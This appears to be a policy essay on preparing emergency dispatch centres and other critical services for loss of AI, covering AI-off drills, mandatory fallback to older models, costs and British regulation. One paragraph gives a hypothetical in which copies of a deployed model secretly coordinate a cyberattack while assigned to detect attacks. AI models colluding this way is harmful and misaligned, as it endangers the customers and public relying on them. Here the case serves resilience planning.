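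The author acknowledges that there is little evidence. Nobody has done a sector-wide study of how AI affects manual skill in petrochemical plants, and the proposal's detailed example is invented. In most documented plants, AI advises or adjusts ordinary controls, while separate safety systems can still shut the process down, so the author is worried mainly about a gradual loss of skill in the future. The proposal doesn't estimate the cost of the drills, and the author accepts that the balance of costs and benefits would probably vary by sector.

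Seventy-two hours is longer than any of OpenAI's seven outages, but shorter than the disruption after the hospital ransomware attack or the week that a shutdown order could last. It seems reasonable as a single number for planning, because managers preparing for an outage of that length have to think about sleep, replacement staff and several shift changes.

A 72-hour live test would be hard to justify in a dispatch centre. At 60 calls an hour, it would expose 4,320 callers to the test, compared with 160 in the quiet-shift drill. A dispatch centre also cannot end a failed test by shutting down, as a chemical plant can, because people keep calling.

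The centre could instead test the 72 hours in parts. It could hold the live drill on a quiet shift, simulate the busiest hours and check that it could fill the 18 extra shifts. At least one drill should continue through a change of shift, because improvised procedures caused trouble at shift changes after the ransomware attack.

### Mandatory fallback to weaker models

Another proposal would make AI companies responsible for the fallback. If a company learned that its newest model was dangerous, it would switch customers to an older, weaker model that it trusted more, or to a system without AI. Regulators would require the company to prepare and test this switch in advance, much as hospitals must have backup power.

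In the proposal's example, a company uses GPT-5 to watch for cyberattacks, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of the model are working together to launch one. OpenAI notifies customers and sends their requests to GPT-4, with instructions adapted to the older model. The customer also has human security experts on call until OpenAI fixes the problem. The argument for making this compulsory is that an AI company receives the profits from keeping a model running, while the rest of society would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe.

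The author had spent only about 15 hours on the idea, was not confident in it, and didn't know how it compared with other AI policy priorities. The proposal also mostly doesn't specify what should replace the AI in each case.

The main attraction for a dispatch centre is speed, because an automatic switch could happen before the queue grows. But a weaker, older model may sort calls less accurately, so it isn't necessarily safer for callers. The AI company can't test this alone, so the centre would also have to run its known-answer calls through the older model. The company would have to keep that model available and reserve enough computing capacity for all its customers to switch at once.

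The weaker model wouldn't help if a minister shut down the data centre that hosted both models, as the British clause would have allowed. A centre should therefore still have to run AI-off drills under a rule of this kind.

### Cost, false assurance and differences between sectors

The eight-hour live drill in the example centre needs seven people beyond the normal shift, or 56 hours of work. Monthly drills would take 672 hours a year, about a third of one full-time job, not counting planning and repairs. A large centre could probably spare that time. It would be much harder for a rural centre with two dispatchers on duty, so a law should let neighbouring centres share a drill team.

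A legal duty can also make managers overconfident. If the example centre held a quiet-shift drill once a year and a full test every five years, it would comply with a yearly testing rule, but by the earlier calculation its fallback would be broken about 22% of the time.

Penalties for failed drills would lead managers to choose easier ones. A regulator should instead penalise a centre that holds no drill, hides the results or leaves a known fault unrepaired. New clause 11 would have supported this by requiring a record of results and repairs. An outside observer would also help, since managers who write their own reports may leave out the worst parts of a drill.

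Britain's dispute over a single cyber regulator is partly about whether one rule can suit every sector. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Birt has proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because he considers the bill's 12 sectors too narrow. The government has so far rejected a single regulator. Its position makes sense for failure-test rules that set limits and durations, because a bank can delay some payments for an hour but a dispatch centre can't delay a call about a heart attack.

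Common rules could still require every critical service that relies on AI to include the loss of all its AI models in its tests, measure the time to safe manual control, and test again after a major change. Sector regulators would set the limits and the intervals between tests. For dispatch, a regulator could require one AI-off drill each year on a quiet live shift and another in a simulated busy night, and exempt centres that use AI only for tasks such as live captions.
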